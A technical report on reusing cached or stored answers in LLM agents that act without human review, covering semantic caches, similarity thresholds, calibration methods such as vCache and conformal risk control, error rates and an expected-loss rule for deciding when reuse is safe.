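# Reusing cached and unverified answers in AI agents that act without human review

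## What gets reused, and what changes when the system acts

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, normally writes a new reply to every request. Each reply costs money and can take several seconds, and many requests repeat earlier ones, so operators store old answers and reuse them. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) cites search engines as a precedent, since they have long stored result pages because a small set of queries keeps coming back. Users of LLM services ask the same questions in different words. *Overview of semantic caching*, from the documentation for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, cites benchmarks in which reuse cut model costs by up to 86% and delay by up to 88%, though these are a vendor's best cases.

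In this report, a stored answer is any earlier answer, plan or tool result that a system keeps for reuse, whether a person or a program wrote it. Reusing stored answers developed around chatbots, where a person reads the reply. The practice has since spread to agents, which are AI systems that write text and also take actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund. Some agents act without human review, so no person approves an action before it takes effect. If such an agent relies on a wrong stored answer, the mistake reaches a customer's account or a patient's chart before anyone has looked at it.

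### Finding text by meaning

Much of the technology for reuse comes from document search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the method to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues, who combined a text generator with a document retriever. The model still runs on every request, so a RAG system by itself reuses documents but writes a new answer each time.

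A retriever uses embeddings to measure how close texts are in meaning. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text, and the network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. In an example from Microsoft, the embedding for the word "Hello" begins −0.0218, −0.0072, −0.0286. Alibaba Cloud's *Cache*, the manual for the company's caching service, gives "Apple phone" and "iPhone" as an example of differently worded phrases with very close embeddings.

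Each list defines a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such directions. For embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score measures how similar one model's embeddings of the texts are, so a different model will give the same pair a different score.

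### Kinds of store

An exact cache returns an old reply only when the new request matches an old one character for character. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway between applications and models, has an add-on called *ai-cache* that computes a fingerprint of the prompt and looks for the same fingerprint in its store. If it finds no match, it can then compare meanings, but only if the operator has turned on that second layer.

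A semantic cache returns an old answer when a new question is similar enough in meaning to an old one. In an AWS example, an office helpdesk receives the questions "How do I install the VPN app on my laptop?" and "Steps to get VPN working on my computer". An exact cache calls the model for both because the wording differs, while a semantic cache calls it once.

Agent memory holds records of an agent's own past work. In Du's example, a support agent that handles returns keeps a record of each case. After hundreds of cases, it may condense the pattern into a rule, such as that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express replacement. No one at the company needs to have written or approved this rule. The agent may also keep scripts for processing returns. Its decisions determine what it stores, and the stored material shapes its next decisions. Du warns that one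 bad entry can pollute the store for many steps afterwards.

Stored plans and tool results are even closer to action. *Workload-Aware Caching for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes systems that extract a reusable template from a finished task and adapt it to the next similar one. Even an ordinary semantic cache can hold such things. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues) lists calls to outside software, retrieved financial reports and database queries among the contents that existing caches support.

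Community-written answers come from outside the operator's systems. Members of the public, or their agents, post them on a shared site, where other agents find them. The operator whose agent retrieves such an answer did not commission it and may not know who wrote it.

Prompt caching, also known as prefix caching, reuses a model's intermediate calculations rather than its answers. When a model reads a prompt, it calculates intermediate states for every token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI saves those states for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later request begins in exactly the same way. The model still processes any new text and generates a new response, so two identical requests can produce different outputs. *TVCACHE* (2026), a paper on caching tool results, uses "prompt caching" as another name for semantic caching, which does reuse answers. An operator who hears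 that a product "uses caching" would therefore need to find out which kind is meant.

### One lookup, step by step

Semantic caching for LLMs dates from GPTCache, an open-source program from the database company Zilliz. Both Fu and Feng (2023), in *GPTCache*, and Wu and colleagues describe how a lookup works.

1. A pre-processor strips the request down to the part that distinguishes it, for instance by removing standing instructions that every request carries. Without this step most requests would look alike, and nearly all of them could match something.
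2. An embedding model turns what remains into a list of numbers.
3. A database built for such lists finds the handful of stored questions whose embeddings lie nearest.
4. A second, slower model compares the new question with each of these candidates and scores the similarity again.
5. If the best score reaches a preset threshold, 0.8 by default, the program returns the stored answer and the LLM never runs. This is a hit. Otherwise the request is a miss: it goes to the LLM, and the program stores the new question and answer for next time.

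Fu and Feng found that a cache hit took about 0.3 seconds on an ordinary laptop, while a reply from OpenAI's service took 3 seconds on average.

Steps 3 and 4 compare the new question with an old one, but the procedure never checks whether the old answer suits the new question. Step 5 also stores new answers without checking that they are correct.

AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba all build semantic caching into their cloud platforms, and Google Cloud's *SemanticCacheLookup policy* documents another version. According to Wu and colleagues, the AWS, Azure and Alibaba versions simplify GPTCache's design by using one embedding model for both rounds of comparison, so step 4 no longer provides a check by a different model. Threshold settings also differ between vendors. Alibaba Cloud recommends a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9, where higher means stricter. On Azure a lower score means a closer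 match, and Microsoft suggests starting at 0.05, so an engineer who copied 0.85 from Alibaba's manual to Azure would get a very permissive cache.

In a worked example in Alibaba's manual, the store holds an answer to "When will my package arrive?" and the threshold is 0.85. "What is the estimated delivery time for my package?" scores 0.89 and "Can my package be delivered today?" scores 0.86, so both get the stored answer. "Where can my package be delivered today?" scores 0.83 and goes to the model. Elsewhere the manual gives a sample answer that several phrasings would share: the package will arrive before 3 p.m. tomorrow. That answer is true of one parcel on one day, but a second customer who typed the identical question would score 1.0 and, unless the operator keeps customers' entries separate, would receive the first customer's delivery time.

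### Four ways a stored answer can be wrong

Microsoft warns customers that semantic caching can return responses that are "incorrect, outdated, or unsafe" for the current request. These problems have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

A customer might ask a company's support agent how to pause a subscription when the agent's semantic cache holds an answer about how to cancel one. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, use this pair to show why similarity is a poor substitute for correctness, because the two questions score as highly similar but need different answers. Returning the stored answer would be a false hit, even if that answer was right for the original question. Fu and Feng suspect that embedding models are prone to this error because most of them were tuned for search, where a result with the opposite meaning is still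 on topic and does little harm in a list of ten. A cache returns only one answer, so a mismatch does more harm. On the benchmarks that Xin and Abouelseoud studied, using a loose fixed threshold led to wrong answers on 11–34% of requests, although their own human check suggests that noise in the benchmark labels inflates such figures.

A cached answer can be wrong even when the new question matches the old one exactly. Suppose that in January the company lets customers pause for three months, and in March it cuts the limit to one. If a customer asks in April exactly what another customer asked in January, the cache will return the January answer, which is now stale. Raising the threshold doesn't prevent this, because the two questions are identical.

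An answer may also have been wrong from the start. A cache stores whatever the model wrote, including errors, and the usual tests of caches do not detect them. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a cache that keeps wrong answers below a limit the operator sets, but it defines the "true" response as the one the model itself would give. *Many Steps into One* (2026) reports tests of a rebuilt vCache against independently known correct answers, on tasks where the model was right only 8–38% of the time. Between 62% and 92% of the cache's hits were wrong, in line with the model's own failure rate. A stronger model would store fewer wrong answers, but vCache's guarantee would still cover only agreement with the model.

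Finally, someone may have planted the answer in the cache, which is known as poisoning. Wu and colleagues poisoned the caches of all three big cloud platforms with only an ordinary user's access.

### From reading an answer to carrying it out

When the subscription company's system is only a chatbot, the customer who asked about pausing reads instructions for cancelling. Most people will notice the word "cancel", feel some irritation and ask again. By reading the answer before acting on it, the customer checks it at the one moment when checking takes little effort.

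If an agent that can operate the billing system uses the same store, the false hit can become an action in two ways. The stored entry may be the command that cancels a subscription, which the system replays, or it may be text that guides the agent in writing its own command. Either way, the subscription ends. The customer sees a message that the request is complete and doesn't learn what happened until the service stops, perhaps after losing saved data or an old price that the company no longer offers. If the action is a refund or a trade, money has already moved by the time the customer finds out.

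Human readers catch only some errors. A customer who asks about pausing can spot a reply that gives cancellation instructions, but can't tell that a three-month limit became a one-month limit in March, because the outdated sentence reads just as well as the current one. Removing the reader therefore probably does the most harm with false hits, which readers were good at catching, and less with answers that are stale or were never right. For every kind of error, though, there is less chance to undo it before it has consequences when the system acts without review.

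Actions also break an assumption behind semantic caching. *TVCACHE* explains that a semantic cache treats the path from prompt to response as stateless, as if sending the same text twice changed nothing. But a tool call may change something, and then reuse can fail by doing too little as well as too much. If the cache replays "Your subscription is now paused" but sends no command to the billing system, the customer keeps paying. Vendors still sell the technique for agents. AWS's overview recommends it for "agentic" applications, such as a compliance agent that reuses earlier policy lookups.

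### Two denominators for error

Published error rates for caches are easy to misread, because the same count of wrong answers can be divided by two different totals. Suppose the support agent receives 1,000 requests. The store serves 300 of them, and 50 of those 300 get a wrong answer. Measured against all requests, the error rate is 5%. Measured against reused answers, it is about 17%. The hit rate, which is the share of requests that the store serves, connects the two:

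errors per request = hit rate × errors per hit

In the example, 0.05 = 0.30 × 0.167. Cui and colleagues, Schroeder and colleagues, and Xin and Abouelseoud all use total requests as the denominator for their headline figure. An operator's error budget, the largest share of requests that may receive a wrong stored answer, uses the same denominator. When Xin and Abouelseoud assess a verifier, a model that judges whether a stored answer may be used, they instead report the share of approved answers that are wrong.

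Fu and Feng's two tests of GPTCache show how much the figures can differ. In the first test, the cache held a paraphrase of every query, while in the second, half of the queries were unrelated to anything stored. A hit counted as wrong if ChatGPT rated the new question and the stored one as too dissimilar.

| | Requests | Hits | Wrong hits | Errors per request | Errors per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
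| Subscription example | 1,000 | 300 | 50 | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| GPTCache, first test | 1,000 | 876 | 39 | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| GPTCache, second test | 1,160 | 570 | 21 | 1.8% | 3.7% |

Errors per request fell by more than half from the first test to the second, but errors per hit barely changed. Most of the apparent improvement came from unrelated questions that matched nothing in the store and so only increased the number of requests.

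The gap between errors per request and errors per reused answer widens as hits become rarer. On a stream of web search queries with an error budget of 1% of requests, Cui and colleagues measured a hit rate of about 3.5% for vCache, so almost 29% of the reused answers could be wrong before the cache exceeded its budget. The actual share was lower, because vCache used only 12–55% of its budget on this stream and two others in shuffled order. In one test on a stream whose content drifted over time, vCache overran its budget by as much as 43%. Errors per request is a useful measure of how much a cache degrades a search page's service overall, but an agent about to end a customer's subscription based on a single hit faces the risk that this particular stored answer is wrong.

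## Deciding which requests may be answered from a store

GPTCache searches its store for every request, whether the customer wants a definition or a refund. A safer design sorts requests first and searches only when a stored answer could be appropriate. Most of this sorting depends on the kind of request, not its exact wording, so the operator can decide much of it in advance.

### Five questions

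1. What does a wrong answer cost?
2. Can someone undo the action that follows from it?
3. Does the right answer depend on who is asking, or on the conversation so far?
4. How fast do the facts change?
5. Can the system consult an authoritative source cheaply?

The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the agent does with it. A wrong limit for pausing a subscription does little harm in a chat reply, but if the agent uses it to set up a pause, someone has to correct the account and perhaps a bill as well.

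A mistaken action usually does less harm if someone can undo it and notices in time. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides tool calls into informational requests, such as a weather lookup, and commands, such as sending a message or starting a transaction. One tool can handle both, since a messaging tool may read the latest message or send a new one, so the tool's name alone doesn't show which kind a request is. ToolCaching uses a language model to label each request, with nearly 90% accuracy, so more than one in ten labels are wrong. Developers can instead state a tool's effects in its description. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that a model trained without such notes learned to ask for confirmation based on the names of particular tools, and asked much less often when given new ones.

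Requests whose answers depend on the user are easy to misclassify. Hariharan, in *Semantic Caching in Agentic AI*, a post for the database company Redis, describes a shopping assistant in which product specifications are the same for everybody but each customer has a different cart. One of his sample programs sorts requests by keyword. It checks for "what is" before "my cart", so it would treat "what is in my cart" as a product question and store the answer for 24 hours. Hariharan warns against using that program in production. He also describes sorting by the tools that the agent called, which is more reliable but works only after the agent has run. This can keep a cart out of the store, but it can't determine whether to search the store before running the agent. For that he suggests comparing each new request with labelled examples, which takes 20–50 milliseconds. His samples store answers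 to unrecognised requests for six hours by default. An agent that acts without review should instead answer those requests afresh.

Caching often brings little benefit where facts change quickly. In *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report hit rates of 40–60% for highly repetitive categories of requests and 5–15% for volatile or rarely repeated ones. Searching a remote store takes about 30 milliseconds whether or not it finds anything, and they estimate that a category needs a hit rate of 15–20% to break even.

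The last question concerns the system of record, the authoritative live source for a fact, such as the order database, the price feed or a patient's chart. Live lookups are often cheap. Zhai and colleagues list a weather query at $1.60 per thousand calls and a web search at about $5 per thousand, so reusing a stored result saves about half a cent at most, plus a second or two. An agent can also split the answer, taking the explanation of how deliveries work from the store and the delivery date from the order database.

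### The expected-loss rule

The answers to these questions feed into a simple comparison. Let L be the loss from a wrong answer and c the saving each time the system reuses one. Let p_s be the chance that the stored answer is wrong for this request, and p_f the chance that a fresh answer would be. Reuse then costs p_s × L on average, while a fresh answer costs c + p_f × L. Reuse without a check pays only if the first sum is smaller, which is to say if

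(p_s − p_f) × L < c

Basu (2026), in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, puts an agent's model calls at $0.01 to $0.10 each, and a cost-tracking example in AWS's *Best practices* uses $0.015, so $0.02 is a reasonable value for c. If a wrong answer costs $0.50, reuse saves money as long as it adds less than 4 percentage points of error. At $60 per wrong answer, the limit falls to 0.033 points, or one extra wrong answer in 3,000 reuses.

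Both probabilities must cover only the requests that the store would serve, so p_s is errors per hit, not errors per request. For p_f, a model's overall error rate may be too high, because questions that many people ask are probably easier than average.

Mismatches and changed facts add to the errors the model made when it wrote the stored answer, so p_s is normally higher than p_f. The exception is an answer that somebody has corrected or approved. AWS promotes a store of curated, verified answers as a way to reduce invented answers in healthcare, finance and legal services. If such answers are wrong less often than the model's fresh answers, even after allowing for mismatches, the left side of the rule is negative and reuse is worthwhile however large the loss.

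A check changes the sum. Suppose that checking costs v per stored answer and catches a share r of the wrong ones, which the system then replaces with fresh answers. As long as the check rejects few answers overall, the rule becomes approximately

((1 − r) × p_s − p_f) × L < c − v

*Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeCache, a system that uses similarity only to find a candidate answer. It then checks whether the conditions under which that answer was safe, such as the user's authorisation, the state of the tools and the date, match those of the new request. If reuse is clearly safe, the stored answer goes straight to the user. Doubtful cases go to a verifier, and the model answers the rest. On 3,225 test pairs, the most cautious setting safely served 36% of requests from the store, and 0.18% of its hits were wrong.

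Pan and colleagues then tested two setups without the verifier. When they sent every doubtful case to the model, no wrong answers got through, but the share of requests served safely from the store fell by 13 points. When they reused every doubtful answer unchecked, that share rose by only 0.3 points and wrong hits rose to almost 1%. These figures imply that about 2.7% of the doubtful answers were unsafe and that the verifier caught roughly four in five of those, though this estimate is based on only a dozen or so unsafe answers.

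Suppose that a check costs $0.002 and that fresh answers are never wrong, an assumption that makes reuse look worse. Reusing doubtful answers like these unchecked would then be worthwhile only where a mistake costs less than about $0.75. Using the verifier raises that limit to between $3 and $4, which is useful for a help desk but far too low for a $60 refund.

Checking a stored answer can also take as much time as reusing it saves. In *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shah (2026) requires a stored answer to pass four tests, covering the question, the evidence, the version of the source and whether fresh evidence supports the answer. The median response took 4–7% longer than with no answer cache. That arrangement would not help an operator who wanted speed, but it might still reduce model fees.

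### Errors across a long task

An agent may draw on the store many times in one task. If it reuses 20 answers and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

so about 18% of tasks contain an error. This treats the errors as independent. If they cluster, because one bad entry misleads several steps, fewer tasks go wrong but each goes wrong in more places. To keep the share of affected tasks below 1%, each reused answer would need an error rate of about 0.05%.

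Errors in fresh answers also compound. At a 0.5% error rate, 9.5% of tasks that use 20 fresh answers would contain at least one error. If any error spoils the task and costs $60, reusing stored answers instead would save $0.40 per task in model calls but add about $5.20 in expected losses.

Estimating the cost of an error separately for each step can make that cost look too low. On a help page, a wrong answer to "How many days does a customer have to return an item?" costs fifty cents. When an agent uses that answer to decide on a $60 refund, an error costs $60, so the lookup should meet the standard for the refund.

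### Replies that depend on the conversation

In *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026) tested how well similarity identifies reusable answers once a conversation is under way. They used five collections of dialogues, covering open-ended chat, cinema bookings, maths tutoring, help based on documents, and customer service. For each follow-up message, they found the closest match in another conversation, comparing both the message and what came before it. A language model then judged whether the reply from the other conversation would be acceptable.

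Similarity ranked the candidates poorly. Atalar and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen acceptable reuse above a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Similarity had an AUC between 0.62 and 0.74, with customer service the lowest of the five. They also trained a model on the judge's verdicts to predict the risk that a reuse would be unacceptable, using features such as the two messages, their histories, the stored reply and the position in the conversation. Its risk scores had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.89.

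The difference between similarity and the learned score matters most when an operator sets a minimum quality. If at least 80% of reused replies had to be acceptable, similarity could be used to answer 17% of the cinema follow-ups and almost none of the customer-service ones. With the learned score, those shares rose to 39% and 14%, but there was no improvement in maths tutoring. The 80% standard is low, since it allows one reused reply in five to be unacceptable.

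Atalar and colleagues built a cache around the learned score, with a serving rule that matches the expected-loss rule if fresh answers are never wrong. With room for 1,000 entries, its acceptable reuses avoided 35–41% of the cost of generating replies, against at most 22–25% for the other caches they tried. The cache also gave unacceptable replies to 8.2% of cinema requests and 13.1% of tutoring requests, or about a quarter and a third of the replies it reused. It still came out ahead because the experiment priced a bad reply at the cost of one expensive model call, a few cents at most. If L were $60, a one-in-four chance of error would cost $15 per reuse on average. The analysis also assumes that a reused reply doesn't change how the conversation continues, but a wrong reply in an agent's history can affect its next action.

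Short user messages are the hardest to match. "Yes, that's right" appears often in the cinema bookings, but the correct response depends on the film, cinema and time the customer has chosen. When two conversations had different histories but the same latest message, the reply from one was acceptable in the other only 45% of the time in cinema bookings and 22% in tutoring. A threshold based on the message alone cannot separate these cases, because the messages are identical.

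A support agent might offer to pause one customer's subscription and to cancel another's, and both customers might reply "yes, do it". If the store matches only that message, the agent could reuse the second customer's answer and cancel the first customer's subscription. Matching the conversation history as well would not make the answer safe to reuse, because a customer's "yes" authorises only one action on that customer's own account.

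Other follow-ups can be looked up once the missing context is added. Hariharan suggests having a model rewrite them as complete questions before searching, so that "What about Sony ones?" becomes a request for Sony wireless headphones under $100. AWS recommends searching with the current message plus the relevant facts from the conversation. Rewriting takes an extra model call on each turn, which reduces c, but it makes requests easier to sort. For example, "Yes, do it" becomes "cancel my subscription now", which is plainly a command. In open-ended chat, rewriting is hardly worthwhile, because every cache that Atalar and colleagues tested could safely serve only 1–2% of follow-ups.

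### Should a stored answer ever lead to an action?

Engineers disagree about which requests may be answered from a store. Zhai and colleagues bar every command from their cache because some commands have irreversible effects. Hariharan does the same for cart and checkout operations. *SpecBox* (2026), which describes a system for running agents' tools, takes a middle position. It allows differently worded calls to share a result only if they use the same deterministic tool, since looser matching could merge calls with different side effects.

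Other sources are more permissive. *Muscle-Mem, a behavior cache for AI agents*, by edunteman, presents software that records an agent's tool calls and replays them when the same task returns, handing control back to the agent if it detects an unusual case. AWS's *AGENTCOST02-BP03 Use intelligent caching to reduce redundant model invocations*, part of the company's guidance on building agents, recommends storing plans and using semantic caching, for example with a similarity above 0.95. It advises developers to vary cache lifetimes by type of task but makes no exception for tasks that end in an action. AWS's *Best practices* lists medical, legal and financial applications as the best uses for a 0.95 threshold.

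The main argument for allowing reuse is that fresh answers can also be wrong. Basu compared two ways of sorting 1,102 requests into eight kinds of task. A language model with 20 billion parameters, given no examples, was right 68.8% of the time. A far smaller classifier, trained on eight examples of each kind, was right 91.1% of the time. An agent that used the classifier to choose a stored plan would have misidentified the kind of task less often than one that relied on the model. This result may not generalize well. The classifier was right only 55.3% of the time on a harder test with 20 kinds of task, drawn from real uses of agents and assistants, and a 20-billion-parameter model is small by the standards of late 2026.

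Under the expected-loss rule, a stored answer's errors need no justification up to p_f, the error rate of a fresh answer. A copy of a model's answer already has those errors, so the saving must outweigh the expected loss from the errors that reuse adds. Among the competing caches that Pan and colleagues tested, the most accurate had 0.8% wrong hits. On a $60 action, that is an expected loss of $0.49 per reuse, compared with a saving of $0.02. SafeCache's rate of 0.18% gives an expected loss of $0.11, which still exceeds the saving.

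Even an operator with a better cache would find it hard to prove that it was better. If someone inspects n hits and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that reuse adds less than 0.033 percentage points of error would therefore require inspecting around 9,000 hits of the same kind without finding an error. AWS describes the risk at a 0.95 threshold as "very low", which is too imprecise to show whether a cache meets that standard.

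Banning stored answers for all actions would be too strict. If an agent puts a support ticket in the wrong queue, a colleague moves it, and the loss may be $0.50 of staff time. The rule allows 4 points of extra error in that case, and a decent cache can stay within that limit. An agent can also base a refund decision on a stored return policy that staff have approved, if it confirms that the policy is the current version and reads the order from the database.

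Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for two practices. Zhai and colleagues refuse to return a command's old result, and they are right to refuse whatever the savings from reuse, because replaying a confirmation doesn't carry out the action. Muscle-Mem runs the commands again, so the action does take place, but the recorded steps may no longer fit the case. The expected-loss rule can be used to assess this second practice if someone measures how often the steps fail. It is less useful where money can't repair the harm, as with a wrong prescription, or where the law requires a fresh decision.

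### Four treatments

Besides reusing a stored answer freely, reusing it after a check or not reusing it, a system can give it to the model as a hint for writing a new answer. AWS News' *Reducing hallucinations in LLM agents with a verified semantic cache* (2025) describes a design that returns a verified answer directly when the match is above 80%, gives it to the model as guidance between 60% and 80%, and ignores it below 60%. A hint can improve an answer that the system would have had to generate anyway, but it saves little because the model still runs, and the model may copy a mistake from it.

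The table below assumes that the agent acts without human review. "Reuse freely" means that the agent can use a stored answer without checking it each time, though the answer must still be a suitable match for the request and have an expiry date.

| Type of request | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General explanation, the same for everyone | "What's the difference between OLED and QLED?" | Reuse freely |
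| Read-only result on which nothing costly depends | This afternoon's weather in London | Reuse freely until it expires |
| Cheap action that someone can easily reverse | Choosing a queue for a support ticket | Reuse freely if measured errors satisfy the rule |
| Policy that will guide an action | How long a customer may pause a subscription | Reuse after a check that the version is current and covers this customer |
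| Follow-up rewritten as a complete question | "Show me Sony wireless headphones under $100" | Reuse after a check |
| Unusual case that resembles an earlier one | A complaint about a parcel that arrived damaged and late | Use only as a hint |
| Partial match with an approved answer | A question about pausing, when the store covers only cancelling | Use only as a hint |
| Personal or fast-changing fact that will guide an action | Order status, account balance, current share price | Never reuse; read the system of record |
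| Confirmation or other reply with no meaning of its own | "Yes, do it" | Never reuse |
| Result of a command | "Your refund is complete" | Never reuse |
| Request that the system can't classify | "Sort this out for me" | Never reuse |

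## How similar two questions must be

Even when a request is suitable for caching, such as a general question about types of screen, the cache has to find a stored answer to the right question. It judges this only by how similar the new question is to the nearest stored one. The operator cares about the error budget (δ), but many caches don't link the similarity to that budget.

### One threshold for every question

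A cache with a fixed threshold, such as GPTCache's default of 0.8, serves every match that scores at or above it. This rule doesn't use δ, so the error rate depends on which questions arrive. Xin and Abouelseoud measured the error rate on two public collections. LmArena contains prompts from a site where people compare chatbots, along with paraphrases that a model wrote, and SearchQueries contains web searches. Both collections sort questions into classes, and all the questions in a class should share an answer. A hit counts as wrong if the new question and the cached one belong to different classes.

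| Threshold | LmArena: hit rate | Errors per request | Errors per hit | SearchQueries: hit rate | Errors per request | Errors per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40.1% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% | 28.1% | 4.7% | 16.6% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 10.9% | 1.4% | 12.6% |

None of these settings meets a 1% error budget. On LmArena, moving from 0.97 to 0.99 halved both the hits and the errors, so each reused answer was no less likely to be wrong. The measured error rates are partly due to bad labels. SearchQueries, for example, puts "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card" in different classes. Xin and Abouelseoud estimate from one human annotator's check that 81–88% of the hits labeled wrong above 0.97 were fine to reuse. With that correction, the error rate on LmArena at 0.97 falls from 5.2% to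 0.95%, which is within the 1% budget.

The same similarity threshold can be too loose for one stream of requests and too strict for another. Cui and colleagues tested a threshold of 0.97 on five streams with budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. It exceeded the budget in six of the 15 combinations, by up to ten times, but served only 0.3% of requests on a mixed stream called Combo.

The same score can also mean different things for different questions. "Best workout plan for weight loss" and "best workout routine to lose weight" score only 0.89, yet a human reviewer for Cui and colleagues accepted the reuse. *MVR-cache* (Noshad, Zheng and Wu, 2026) gives an example of the opposite problem, where the nearest match for a favourable review of a crime drama is an unfavourable review of a similar drama. The reviews share most of their subject matter, but a request to classify the reviewer's opinion needs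 a different answer for each.

The operator may not notice such errors. Avdimetaj (2026) points out in *A Measure-Theoretic Account of Semantic Caching* that a false hit reaches the user with a normal success code, so it looks the same as a correct hit on a dashboard that tracks the hit rate.

### Calibrating the threshold on labelled requests

An operator can instead choose the threshold from data. One method, conformal risk control, works as follows:

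1. For a sample of n requests, call the model every time and record whether the nearest stored answer would have been right.
2. For each possible threshold, count the requests k that would have received a wrong stored answer.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ.

With 1,000 labelled requests and δ = 1%, the chosen threshold may produce at most nine errors in the sample. The limit is nine rather than ten because the method allows for the next request being an error. If the sample and the new requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the chance that the next request receives a wrong stored answer is at most δ, averaged over the samples that the operator might have drawn. This guarantee requires no assumption about how similarity relates to correctness.

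Cui and colleagues calibrated a threshold on the first 10% of each stream and then froze it. Errors stayed within every budget on the three streams that they had shuffled. On a stream of 45,000 requests sorted by topic, with a 1% error budget, the final error count was 11.4 to 12.5 times the limit, so about one request in eight received a wrong stored answer. Few real streams are sorted by topic, but a support desk would see a milder version of this after a product launch or an outage. A growing cache also makes the calibration sample less representative, because later requests have more stored questions to match.

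### A separate curve for each stored answer

Schroeder and colleagues designed vCache to learn how far each stored answer can stretch. It handles a request like this:

1. vCache finds the nearest stored question and its similarity score, s.
2. It looks up that entry's labels. Each label comes from an earlier request that matched the entry but went to the model, and it records the similarity and whether the fresh answer agreed with the stored one.
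3. It fits a logistic curve to the labels: Pr(correct | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t))). Here t is the similarity at which the stored answer is right half the time, and γ sets how sharply the chance rises around that point.
4. With few labels, many curves fit about equally well. vCache takes the least favourable curve within a confidence region and discounts its value by the chance ε that the true curve lies outside the region. The result, α, is a pessimistic estimate of the chance that the stored answer is correct.
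5. It computes τ = 1 − δ / (1 − α), trying a range of values for ε and keeping the lowest τ.
6. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above τ, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise the model answers, and the comparison adds a label to the entry.

The formula for τ keeps the error probability within the budget δ. vCache serves the stored answer with probability 1 − τ, which equals δ / (1 − α), and that answer is wrong with probability at most 1 − α. The product of the two is at most δ.

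Suppose δ is 1% and α is 95%. Then τ = 1 − 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.8, so vCache serves the stored answer to one request in five. If 5% of those answers are wrong, the expected error is 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of requests. The table shows other values of α for the same δ, assuming that α is exactly right.

| α | τ | Share served from the store | Errors per request | Errors per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 2% | 1% | 50% |
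| 90% | 0.90 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.80 | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| 98% | 0.50 | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 99% | 0 | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| 99.9% | below 0 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The random draw limits how many customers receive a doubtful answer, but it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. In the first row, vCache stays within the budget by only rarely serving a stored answer that is as likely to be wrong as right. That may be acceptable for a search page. But if an agent uses the answer for a $60 refund, even the 95% row means an expected loss of $3 to save a two-cent model call.

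An operator could add a minimum α below which the cache always calls the model. For the $60 refund, that minimum would be about 99.97%, and few entries would get enough labels to support such a high estimate.

A lack of labels limits vCache even at ordinary budgets. Each entry starts with two artificial labels, one wrong at similarity 0 and one right at similarity 1, and needs four real ones before vCache will reuse it. On the three shuffled streams, Cui and colleagues found that 33–64% of vCache's decisions involved an entry with fewer than four real labels. This is one reason vCache used only 12–55% of its budget there. When they chose the best threshold for each entry with all the labels known in advance, they reached at least four times vCache's hit rate at the same budget.

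vCache's confidence region does prevent errors. *Many Steps into One* reports a test of a rebuilt vCache without it. The hit rate rose to about 85%, but accuracy fell below that of calling the model every time, and between 1% and 5.4% of requests received stale answers.

Noshad and colleagues keep vCache's decision rule but change the similarity score. Their system splits each question into segments, usually at punctuation, and finds the closest match for each segment in the other question. It does this in both directions and averages the results. If it only looked for matches to the new question's segments, "pause my subscription" would fully match a stored question that said "pause my subscription and refund last month", because the stored question contains everything in the new one. Comparing in the other direction shows that the refund has no match.

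The method raised hit rates by up to 37% in tests. Cui and colleagues ran the code at δ = 0.5% on Classification, a collection of prompts that ask a model to assign a category, and hits rose from 9.1% to 12.3% of requests. On SearchQueries at δ = 1%, hits rose only from 3.0% to 3.2%.

### Why two studies disagree about vCache

Cui and colleagues report that vCache served 16.4% of LmArena requests from its cache at δ = 1%, while Xin and Abouelseoud report 1.2%. Both groups used the same embeddings and class labels, started with an empty cache, and checked their versions of vCache against the official code, so the labels can't explain the difference and a simple programming mistake seems unlikely.

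The studies differ in how they ordered requests and which ones they added to the cache. Xin and Abouelseoud replayed the first 60,000 records in their original order and added every request to the cache, including the hits. Cui and colleagues replayed 51,037 records in five random orders and added only the misses.

Adding hits to the cache could reduce reuse because each new entry starts without real labels. Suppose an entry about pausing a subscription has enough labels to be reused. If its first hit adds a near-copy to the cache, the next customer's question may be closer to the copy, which has to collect its own labels before it can be reused. If the cache adds only misses, the established entry stays nearest for longer and can keep serving hits.

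Some of the figures fit this explanation. When Xin and Abouelseoud raised the budget δ from 3% to 7%, the hit rate grew only from 3.1% to 3.6%, so a shortage of labels was probably limiting vCache more than the budget was. Restoring two artificial labels that an earlier version of their program had left out multiplied the hit rate by between 4.4 and 29, so a small change in the number of labels can evidently have a large effect.

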